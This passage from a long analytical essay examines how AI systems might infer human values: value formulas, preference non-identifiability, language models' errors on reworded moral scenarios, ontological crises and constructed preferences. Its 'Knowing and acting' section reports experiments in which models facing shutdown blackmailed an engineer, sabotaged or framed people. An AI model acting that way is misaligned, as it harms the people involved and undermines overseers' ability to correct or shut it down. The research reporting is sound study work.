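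This happens because Impact uses V(x), the total value of x, which already includes the value of whatever x leads to. Leaving fever off the list doesn't fully solve the problem. If the AI applies the formula to *not* having flu, it gets +100, because avoiding flu prevents the fever. The difference between flu and no flu is then 200 instead of 100, and the vaccine again comes out at 12.

The repair is to count only the intrinsic value of each outcome. If r(not x) is 0 for every x, the formula becomes

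V(o) = r(o) + the sum over all x of r(x) × [P(x | do(o)) − P(x | do(not o))]

Flu now has an intrinsic value of 0 and fever has an intrinsic value of −100, so the vaccine is worth 6 before counting the sore arm, no matter how many steps the AI lists between the injection and the fever.

The repaired formula still assumes that intrinsic values can be added together. This assumption fails for the patient who wants extra years of life only with an intact mind. An AI can account for that preference by rating whole combinations of outcomes and comparing their expected value with and without o. This partly brings back the earlier problem of having too many combinations to rate.

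### Telling values from mistakes

A deeper objection concerns the assumption that people act sensibly on their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and limitations. An AI sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, there is some p that makes them fit. All four of these accounts, for example, could predict exactly what Miriam does:

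| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid flu and other harms | Well, with some typical human mistakes |
| The exact opposite | By making the corresponding choices that serve her goals badly |
| Nothing | By following fixed habits, whatever she wants |
| To do whatever she in fact does at each moment | Perfectly |

Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the AI knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more behaviour doesn't help. This makes it stronger than ordinary underdetermination, some of which goes away if the AI can watch a rational person in enough different environments. Whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

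When several theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. The second account is about as short as the first, since it only adds two minus signs. The last two are probably shorter, because a realistic account has to describe human mistakes in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

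Value-to-value inference alone doesn't avoid this result. If the AI reverses the sign of every intrinsic value, the formula reverses the sign of every other value too. Avoiding flu, getting vaccinated and using the spray all become bad, and the reasons fit together as neatly as before.

However, people face the same difficulty and often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. An AI could start with such assumptions too. Even the weak assumption that people usually don't want to be in pain would rule out the reversed account. The assumptions can also come from sources other than behaviour, since people constantly explain their own reasons and each other's. Getting the sign right is therefore a much smaller problem than measuring every bias. An AI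 that assumes too much rationality will predict overly sensible behaviour, as the digital twins did.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision would help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. She can fold, or call and compare cards. If she wants money and works out from the cards that she will probably win, she should call. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and judges from his confident manner that he has the better hand, she should also call. Someone who could see how she reached her decision would know which she wanted. But to do this with a human brain, they would first have to know what its parts represent.

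*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an AI's ability to infer someone's preferences depends on what it assumes about how they choose. The paper considers people who are still learning what they like, such as someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. If the AI assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best but can't reliably learn how much better it is than the others. If it can instead assume that the person keeps making some mistakes but makes worse ones less often, as in the rule used for Miriam, it can infer the sizes of the rewards from how often the person chooses each action, at least if it knows how erratic the person is and where the reward scale starts.

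The vaccination formula depends on how much Miriam values each outcome, so knowing which option she prefers isn't enough. If she prefers being vaccinated, the AI can infer that avoiding flu matters more to her than avoiding a sore arm, but not whether she would accept a new vaccine that puts her in bed for two days.

### Values that resist the arithmetic

Some people say they wouldn't give up certain things for any amount of something else. Psychologists call these protected values. Suppose Ben says he wouldn't sell his dog to a laboratory at any price. If the AI rates the dog's death at −10,000, the formula implies that a large enough payment would change his mind. If it uses minus infinity instead, driving the dog to the beach also becomes infinitely bad, because the drive carries a tiny risk of a fatal crash.

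But Ben does drive to the beach, which suggests that he accepts some risk to the dog's life. He refuses to be someone who sells it. The AI can represent this by giving "Ben sells his dog" its own very large negative value, or by treating it as something the AI must not arrange, while giving ordinary values to ordinary risks. This fits many protected values, but the AI has to learn which acts a person rules out because it can't calculate that from their effects.

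Preference reversals create a different difficulty. Many people choose a high chance of a small prize over a low chance of a large one, yet ask for more money to sell the second. Which bet they appear to value more therefore depends on whether we measure V by their choices or their selling prices. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the order of survey questions can also change people's judgements about their own values.

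The order of events matters as well. *Subjective functions* (2025) reviews experiments in which people preferred a series of payments that rose over time, even when the total was smaller. Adding up the value of each payment can't predict this preference, but an AI could account for it by treating "things are getting better" as a further outcome with its own intrinsic value. The paper offers a similar explanation, that people seek outcomes that are better than they expected.

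Adding outcomes is reasonable as long as each new outcome also predicts other choices. If the AI invents one for every choice that doesn't fit, it will end up with an account like the one in which Miriam wants to do whatever she does. For preference reversals, the AI can include the effect of the question in its model of how people answer, and report a range for V instead of one number. The two bets may be too close in value for a definite ranking, but Ben is unlikely to welcome the microbe however the question is asked.

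### What researchers have built

When the paper appeared, de Font-Reaulx knew of no Bayesian method of inverse reinforcement learning that included a hierarchy of values. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete test of the proposal. In such a test, a system would have to infer a real person's intrinsic values and beliefs about causes, predict how the person would value unprecedented outcomes, and compare its predictions with the person's own judgements.

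Several projects have built parts of such a system. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) presents memo, a programming language for models of how people reason about each other. In one example, Zoe runs into Ali at a bar, infers that he probably works nearby, and can use this to choose where to look for him the next day. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports a Bayesian model that recovers the values behind people's choices in more detail than earlier models of social preferences, and also estimates its own uncertainty. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues split the reward into several named values and learn how much weight each simulated agent gives each one. The weights show which values matter most to an agent, but not which values it holds for the sake of other values.

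The closest test of the formula used language models as subjects. *Utility Engineering* (2025) set up 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two endings. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time, and the other 20% of the time. If a model rates the good ending at 100 and the bad one at 0, it should rate the starting states at 70 and 20. More capable models' ratings followed this pattern more closely. The models' own preferences thus seem to have some instrumental structure, but the experiment doesn't show that the models can infer a person's preferences.

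*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing prediction for a particular user. Its benchmark has 100 fictional users, each with ten preferences that come up in conversation and three more that follow from the same reasons. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want natural cleaning products. The language models tested had more trouble with the preferences they had to infer. However, GPT-4.1 generated the users and their preferences, so the benchmark measures how well the tested models match GPT-4.1's groupings of preferences.

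*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that asks a user a few questions, turns the answers into written rules and applies the rules to new requests. On three sets of ambiguous requests, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83%, 48% and 67% of the time, compared with 50%, 28% and 31% for language models given no information about the user. It also did better than rival methods in a study with 30 people.

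These results show that a short conversation can help an AI with many later decisions. But CLIPR stores rules instead of a model of the user's reasons, and a rule can omit the reason behind it. One user preferred healthy snacks because of a diet. CLIPR's rule was to prefer healthier options over indulgent ones when both are available, with no mention of the diet. If the diet ended, CLIPR would keep suggesting fruit until the user had rejected enough suggestions for it to ask again. A system that stored the reason could change its prediction as soon as it learned that the diet was over.

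Laddering interviews collect such reasons by repeatedly asking people why something matters to them, much as Hume imagined. *LadderTeam* (2026) proposes using a pair of AI agents for these interviews. The answers could supply the links needed to infer one value from another, provided people know their own reasons.

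## How well language models predict human judgements of unfamiliar cases

Developers train large language models on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and much of it is about what people want and why. A model trained on this text might be able to work out unknown values from known ones without being designed to. Nobody has ever reacted to a microbe that destroys the power supply, but few people would expect a current chatbot to predict that Ben would welcome one.

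### The argument that models already know

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had come close to solving part of the problem. He was responding to Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In one of Yudkowsky's old essays, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to get farther from its centre, and a genie throws her out of it. The person didn't specify that she should be alive and unhurt afterwards, but someone asking GPT-4 for help doesn't have to.

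Barnett separates the problem of finding a function that gives the value of any outcome accurately enough for an AI to maximize it safely from the problem of getting an AI to care about that function. Barnett makes no claim about what GPT-4 cares about, but says that it can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and do so in plain words that users can check. Developers could therefore soon ask a model how good an outcome is and use the answer as the value function. In the notation used here, the model's answers would be V′.

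The institute's researchers answer that they always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and that the hard part is making it care about them. Barnett accepts that they never predicted an AI would fail to understand human values, but cites a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*. In the film, Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic, because the goal Mickey gave the broom left out other things he cared about. Barnett takes the talk as evidence that the researchers also expected writing the goal down to be hard, a task that language models have made easier.

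Critics also replied that the harder an AI optimizes a value function, the more accurate that function has to be. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement. But people seldom search a million outcomes for the best one, so accuracy that is enough for them may not be enough for an AI that does. Barnett's evidence was mainly that GPT-4 gave sensible answers and followed instructions as people meant them, and most of what people ask about is familiar.

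### Scenarios with a word changed

The first measurements seemed to support Barnett. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies, from yelling at a waiter to seriously hurting someone. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Some psychologists began to ask whether models could replace human participants.

But the scenarios came from published papers, so the model's training data may have included the same or very similar text. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter. Then 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four language models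 rated both.

In one scenario, a person cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him. People rated this −2.94 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.90. When "shame" was changed to "shave", people's average rose to 0.48, but the model's rating rose only to −3.82. In another scenario, a person campaigns for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners, which people rated 2.60 on average and the model rated 3.86. When the prisoners were rightfully convicted, people's average fell to −1.35, but the model's rating fell only to 3.81.

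| Who rated | Correlation between old and new versions | Agreement with people, old versions | Agreement with people, new versions | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.97 | about 0.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The agreement columns give correlations with people's average ratings. People's average changed sign in eight of the 30 scenarios, while GPT-4o-mini's never did.

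GPT-4o-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with people's ratings of the new scenarios. People's ratings of the old versions had a correlation of 0.54 with those same ratings, so assuming that people would feel the same about both versions would have worked as well as using GPT-4o-mini. That assumption ignores what changed, which is the mistake a recommender makes when it treats Nora's cultivated burger as beef. Llama and CENTAUR predicted the new ratings a little better than the old ratings did, so they must have responded to some of the new meanings.

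CENTAUR is a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychological experiments to predict behaviour in new ones. It was no better than plain Llama here. This extra training evidently didn't teach it which words in a new scenario matter.

The models' errors are partly excusable. Models trained on human text learn to overlook typing errors, and "shave" could easily be a slip for "shame", although Schröder and colleagues told both the people and the models that strange words were not errors. Some of the new scenarios are also very odd, such as the man who stops his wife from leaving Earth, and people disagreed about them more than about the originals. But about 187 people rated each version, so chance could move an average by only a few tenths of a point, far too little to explain the gap.

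A bigger reservation is that all four models are old, and GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even when it was new. A leading model of 2026 might well take into account that the prisoners were guilty. Schröder and colleagues say that some classic failures, such as treating "good" and "bad" as nearly the same, have become less frequent in larger models. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, but they do show that a model can agree almost perfectly with people on known cases and still miss the fact that decides a new one.

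Schröder and colleagues argue more generally that because language models are trained on sequences of text, they should handle new text well when it resembles the old text. They see no reason to expect the same when only the meaning is similar. They also cite a mathematical proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible procedure can find, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. The proof guarantees some failures, but not that they are common or serious. The first argument is also too strong, because GPT-4o-mini had learned something about how people feel about rats, although it did not adjust its rating enough. When traps for stray cats became traps for rats, its rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59, while people's rose from −2.78 to 1.24.

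### What a high correlation can hide

Nearly all the original scenarios were clearly good or clearly bad. Going by the averages that Schröder and colleagues publish, a program that gave every good scenario one score and every bad scenario another would produce ratings that correlate at about 0.99 with people's. The models' correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios are therefore no evidence that they could predict how good or bad people found each act within those two groups.

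Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The ratings from the models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

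The models also used few different scores. People's average ratings took 57 different values over the 60 situations, while one model used nine scores and the other 16. The models therefore often gave exactly the same rating to situations that people saw as very different.

If exaggeration of this kind were uniform, developers could easily correct it by shrinking every score by the same proportion. Identical scores are harder to repair because they don't show which of two acts people consider worse. An AI that acts for Ben often has to choose between two things he dislikes. Suppose he can't attend both his father's operation and a friend's wedding. If V′ scores missing either one at −4, the AI has no basis for choosing, although Ben may mind one ten times as much as the other. The formula for working out values from their consequences also needs accurate magnitudes, because it multiplies each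 value by a change in probability, so the total can be wrong even if V′ gets every sign right.

Developers could ask a model to compare two outcomes directly, which may reveal differences that a rating scale hides. They could also average the model's answers over many ways of asking the question. They would have to check against people's own comparisons to see whether this recovers what people think.

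### The same verdict with different reasons

A model can also predict a judgement correctly while being wrong about what the judgement depends on. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) examined this with a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. In different versions, the doctor says nothing, reports it within the hospital, tells an outside authority or goes to the press. Two earlier samples of 125 and 742 people had judged the doctor's moral character and rated four possible motives: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest, and hostility towards a colleague. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five models, which answered as 200 invented people per version with backgrounds similar to the real samples.

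The models' judgements of which choices reflected well on the doctor broadly matched people's. Like people, most models rated reporting the fraud above staying silent and attributed it more to duty. Their ratings of the other motives differed from people's. On a scale from 1 to 6, people rated a doctor who reported the fraud as no more eager to help others than one who stayed silent (a difference of −0.01), but every model rated the reporting doctor as more eager, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated the reporting doctor 0.66 points higher on hostility, while the models' hostility ratings changed little or in different directions.

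People who thought the doctor was hostile judged the doctor's character less favourably. This link was weaker in four of the five models, and the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was borderline. Suppose the doctor reports the fraud to the press in order to ruin a rival. The models associate exposing fraud with good character, but people hold this motive against the doctor. A model with the pattern that Wu and Dreher found would probably overestimate how favourably people judge this doctor.

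Wu and Dreher did not test such a story, so this is an inference from their results. They also warn that the models' answers clustered near the top of the scale, which can weaken a statistical link, and that the ratings don't show how a person or a model reached a judgement. As with the reworded scenarios, the models tested are not the newest. They include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but none from 2026.

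Wu and Dreher also cite a comparison across 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which language models reproduced simple effects more reliably than interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Such models could easily misjudge the preferences of a patient who wants to live longer only if their mind stays intact.

Predicting from precedent requires only people's verdicts, but value-to-value inference also requires the reasons behind them. Comparing only verdicts on familiar cases doesn't show whether a model has captured those reasons. The rewordings are a better test because they change a reason and almost nothing else.

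### Armstrong's claim about current models

In August 2026, Armstrong argued that current models lack "strong generalisation", the abilities that let people pursue an aim sensibly in a situation they have never met. In his account, a person first notices that something doesn't fit, then picks out the relevant concepts, and finally weighs them to reach a verdict. Armstrong thinks language models are good at the last step, since they can discuss at length how different moral theories would judge a case. But the quality of that discussion depends on how the case is described, and a description that leaves out the central facts can make slavery sound ideal.

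Armstrong tested this by giving Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model made by Anthropic, a disguised version of an old story. In the original, Plato defines a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes plucks a chicken and presents it as Plato's human. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is not a real human, being small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the definition. Claude's answer agreed with the second listener, on the grounds that small, pale or slow people are still people. The answer mentioned Diogenes and included a suggestion that the first listener should have used a plucked bird, but it did not mention the possibility that the fellow was a bird.

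Armstrong's result is weak evidence about how well models predict human judgements. "Fellow" usually means a person, and Armstrong admits that the wording is misleading. He says this is the point, because future models will face descriptions that are wrong by accident or through deliberate deception. That is a fair reason to want models that question descriptions, but he reports only one answer from one model and none from people. Most people would probably also take the fellow for a human, in which case Claude's reply predicted their judgement well.

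One commenter objected that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, whereas the model was given only a few words, and that it might have had no trouble if a camera and a program that describes scenes had supplied the facts. Armstrong answers that such programs also fail in unfamiliar scenes, and that this is why fully autonomous cars don't exist. This example is now partly out of date. *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. It also reported that California had barred them from freeways that month after several entered a construction closure. The cars handle many situations that no engineer planned for, but still fail in some that a human driver would find easy.

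Another commenter took a middle position, saying that language models generalize worse than people do but that people tend to exaggerate the difference. Armstrong says both sides can cite the same record, since one sees models overcoming one weakness after another, while the other sees developers patching each failure with new data until the next unfamiliar situation causes a new failure.

### Proofs can be checked

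The best evidence against Armstrong's general claim comes from mathematics. He suggests that models recombine their training data in ways that can look new to people who haven't seen the originals. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open question about how well computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. However the models found these proofs, they could not have looked them up.

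Armstrong can reply that mathematics is a special case because proofs can be checked. He makes a similar distinction between learning facts and extending values. Observations will eventually contradict an AI's wrong theory about the world, but they won't contradict its wrong idea of what counts as suffering. If an engineer's program miscalculates a logarithm, the mistake may show up when the program calculates that the bridge it is designing would collapse, but an AI that has wrongly concluded that Ben likes scorpions can carry out every plan successfully without anything revealing its mistake.

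An independent checker can also make it safer for an AI to make many attempts. *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), an article in *Live Science*, describes how about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Most attempts at a hard proof can fail without harm as long as a checker recognizes the one that works, so more attempts make success more likely. An AI that searches for the outcome with the highest V′ has no independent checker, because it also uses V′ to choose among its attempts. More attempts can therefore make a poor V′ more dangerous.

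However, some predictions about values can be checked, so the reply goes too far if it means that none can. V records how a person would judge an outcome, so a prediction of Ben's opinion of a new dish is as testable as a weather forecast. Schröder and colleagues checked 30 such predictions with an online survey. Predictions are hard to check when the outcome is a catastrophe, the person can't be asked, or a verbal description is a poor substitute for the outcome itself.

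Success in mathematics may still carry over to part of the task. A model that reasons better will usually be better at predicting what the plastic-eating microbe would do to power lines and hospitals, because that is a factual question. But it cannot learn from a proof how much Ben minds months without electricity. The 2026 results are therefore encouraging evidence that a model could infer the values that depend on consequences, provided it already has the intrinsic values about right. They are much weaker evidence that it could predict people's reactions to a wholly new kind of experience.

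### Knowing and acting

Developers also have to train an AI to act on what it has learned about people's values. This training has its own generalization problem, because it can cover only a small share of the situations where the AI will be used.

A model can predict how people would judge an action and still take it, as researchers at Anthropic found when they placed models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and that the engineer was having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from a model that chose blackmail. The model recognized that threatening to use the affair could be seen as blackmail, but did so anyway because it judged the stakes to be high.

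Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations. In the dilemmas, the model could also act by itself, for instance by sending emails. Outside the situations it was trained for, the model seems to have acted as an AI in a dramatic story would, based on its original training text. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

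Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Researchers then trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values and why the harmful option was wrong lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

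In a different kind of example, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI itself was under no temptation. This set was one twenty-eighth the size of the large one but had the same effect on the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate was 19%.

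This resembles the difference between precedent and reasons, applied to the AI's own conduct. Ten thousand cases of resisting temptation fit both "don't harm people to protect yourself" and "don't take the bait in stories like this one", but the second rule gives no guidance in other kinds of situation. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this ambiguity. They trained models on documents that discussed how a model should behave and why, then gave them identical final training. Models trained on different documents could adopt different values.

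Training on documents alone also had a large effect. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about the constitution and stories in which AIs behaved well, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though few of the documents had anything to do with the test dilemmas. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, as did Claude Opus 4.5. Evidently a model can learn to describe good values without adopting them to the same degree.

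Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5 never took the harmful option in their tests, but that this doesn't guarantee how it will behave in situations the tests leave out. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Such failures may also become harder to catch. Lindsey, who leads work at Anthropic on understanding what goes on inside models, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read what it writes see less of why it acts as it does.

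The evidence is more encouraging for problems that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could improve their methods only because each failure had public tests to score them against, and no such tests exist for a failure that nobody has anticipated.

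Researchers disagree more about what will happen as models improve than about current models. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he says he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over what a typical person would want. But he is very worried about future models.

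## When there may be no settled value to predict

De Font-Reaulx defines the value of an outcome as how a person would judge it if they encountered it. This assumes there is one way they would judge it. Ben would be horrified by a scorpion in the bedroom whether he found it in the morning or at night. His judgement of a stranger outcome might depend on incidental details, such as how he heard about it, or he might have no view at all.

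An AI would need to respond differently in each case. If Ben has a definite view that the AI hasn't discovered, the value is unknown, and better evidence would reveal it. If he would give any of several answers depending on how the matter came up, the outcome has multiple values for him, and the AI needs a way to choose among them. If none of his answers would reflect anything he cares about, the value is absent and there is nothing to predict. Armstrong similarly distinguishes preferences that people haven't spelled out, which more feedback can fill in, from underdefined preferences, which more feedback can't settle by itself.

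### Concepts that stop fitting

People state goals in terms of things like money, temperature or pain. When an AI improves its model of the world, the new model may not contain those things. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model of the world contains.

The paper gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal refers to the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy its goal. Its designers could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which mean the same under any theory. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the region itself,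 and the agent might learn to manipulate the sensor.

De Blanc proposes translating each state in the new model into the old state, or mixture of old states, that it most resembles, and then applying the old goal. A program searches for the translation that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions. For example, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would from the new model directly.

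De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and then learns that there are five. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The program matched the ends with the ends, and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places. This gives the following scores for standing in each place:

| Original goal | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
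|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the second place from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is de Blanc's example, and the second applies the same translation to a different goal. The first goal carries over because both corridors have a right end. The second carries over only partly, because "second from the left" and "two steps from the right end" described the same place in the old corridor but describe places 2 and 3 in the new one. The designers never had to decide which they meant, and the program's half mark for place 3 is a compromise they didn't choose. De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc, works only for one simple kind of model and is too slow for large ones.

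Armstrong calls the general problem model splintering. He says a goal splinters when a better model leaves no natural way to restate it, or several that disagree. He expects this to happen to happiness if people learn to upload minds to computers. Happy people today usually have friends, reasonable health, a body and a continuous sense of who they are, so nobody has to decide which of these happiness requires. An uploaded mind could lack any of them. Armstrong is confident that happiness doesn't require a carbon-based body, and that a statue of a happy person isn't happy. But he thinks there is no fact yet about whether a mind without continuous experience could be happy, and that people will have to choose an answer.

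In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive trained on examples of good and bad business decisions to raise its company's share price. It has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, to work as assistants and companions, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. As the AI planned, the public is appalled, the government bans further production, the company closes, and the shareholders are left with the only such teddies in existence, which are good listeners and raise their owners' status.

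Two concepts splinter here. "Good for shareholders" used to go together with a high share price, but now someone has to compare a worthless share with a valuable teddy. That comparison is unusual but not morally puzzling. It is harder to say whether it was right to make the teddies. A person who first thinks of pets may accept them, while one who first thinks of servants bred to obey may not. Armstrong concludes that people's values for such cases are underdefined but not undefined, since even people who extend their values in different directions rarely decide that the AI should have hacked the stock ticker to show a higher price.

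Scientists face splintering too, but they can drop a concept that fails. Biologists once explained life by a vital force, but gave it up when they could explain living things better without it, and lost nothing they needed. Suppose an AI with the goal "prevent suffering" develops a theory of the brain that has no single thing corresponding to suffering. If it drops the concept, its goal becomes empty, and it could conclude that there is nothing to prevent. It has to work out which states in its new theory matter the way suffering did, and experiments can't settle that.

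Armstrong says that an AI can't discard a feature its goals depend on. This is right as a rule for an AI, but people sometimes discard values. Honour once covered reputation, courage, chastity and revenge, and many societies no longer pursue most of these under a single name. An AI that had faithfully extended Homer's idea of honour might have preserved something people were glad to lose.

Splintering usually leaves several values to predict, and in the strangest cases none. But an outcome can be new without splintering any value. The microbe that eats plastic has never existed, but it would cause blackouts and deaths, which everyone already understands. The AI can restate "keep Ben's father alive" in terms of cells or molecules without choosing between rival meanings.

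### Answers that depend on the question

Even with familiar concepts, people may work out what they prefer only when someone asks. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews about 25 years of experiments on this, one of which took place in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers there compared two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Chance of losing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
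| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 1 in 12 | 24 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 10 in 12 | 5 chips |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. The gamblers chose each about equally often. When they later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the riskier one. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one seem to start from the 79 chips and adjust too little for the low chance of winning them.

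Economists tried to eliminate the reversals by raising the stakes, putting the money on the desk and running the experiments themselves in case people behaved differently around psychologists, but the reversals continued. They finally disappeared in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money when they were inconsistent. This shows that people can learn to give consistent answers, but not which of their original answers was the true one.

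The effect extends to public policy. In another experiment Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. People who have to choose seem to go by the most important feature, while people who have to supply a number seem to give more weight to cost. An AI planning roads could therefore learn opposite policies from the same public, depending on which question its designers asked.

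The wording of a question can even change whether people see something as good or bad. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) told 146 students that their professor would read Walt Whitman's poetry aloud. They asked half of them whether they would pay two dollars to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if paid two dollars. They then told everyone that the reading was free. Of those asked about paying, 35% wanted to attend, compared with 8% of those asked about being paid.

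The students might have taken the question as a hint about the quality of the reading. So in a further experiment, Ariely and colleagues first read out a minute of the poetry, then openly used the last digit of each student's social security number to decide which question they answered. The gap remained, at 49% against 9%. This is awkward for a definition of value that depends on encountering the outcome, because these students had encountered a sample. However, they were still predicting whether they would like the full reading, and nobody measured how much they enjoyed it.

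Related results are less secure. Ariely's group had earlier found that students with high social security numbers offered about $28 for a bottle of wine, while those with low numbers offered about $9. A later study found an effect less than a third as large, and one direct attempt to repeat the experiment failed.

Researchers also disagree about how widely the argument applies. Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that people often construct preferences, but thinks much of the evidence shows only that they find it hard to judge amounts and trade-offs in isolation and so rely on whatever comparison is at hand. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, Simonson also argues that researchers have exaggerated the effect by using methods that maximize it, and that many preferences exist before anyone asks about them. *Preference construction and preference stability* replies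 that a preference can be both constructed and stable, and that Simonson's idea of an "inherent" preference is unclear. The reply matters for value generalization because if Ben works out the same answer each time from the same considerations, an AI can predict it, even if he had no answer until someone asked.

A better test is how often people change their answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), 82 people chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared repeatedly, with only the order of the patients and of their details changed.

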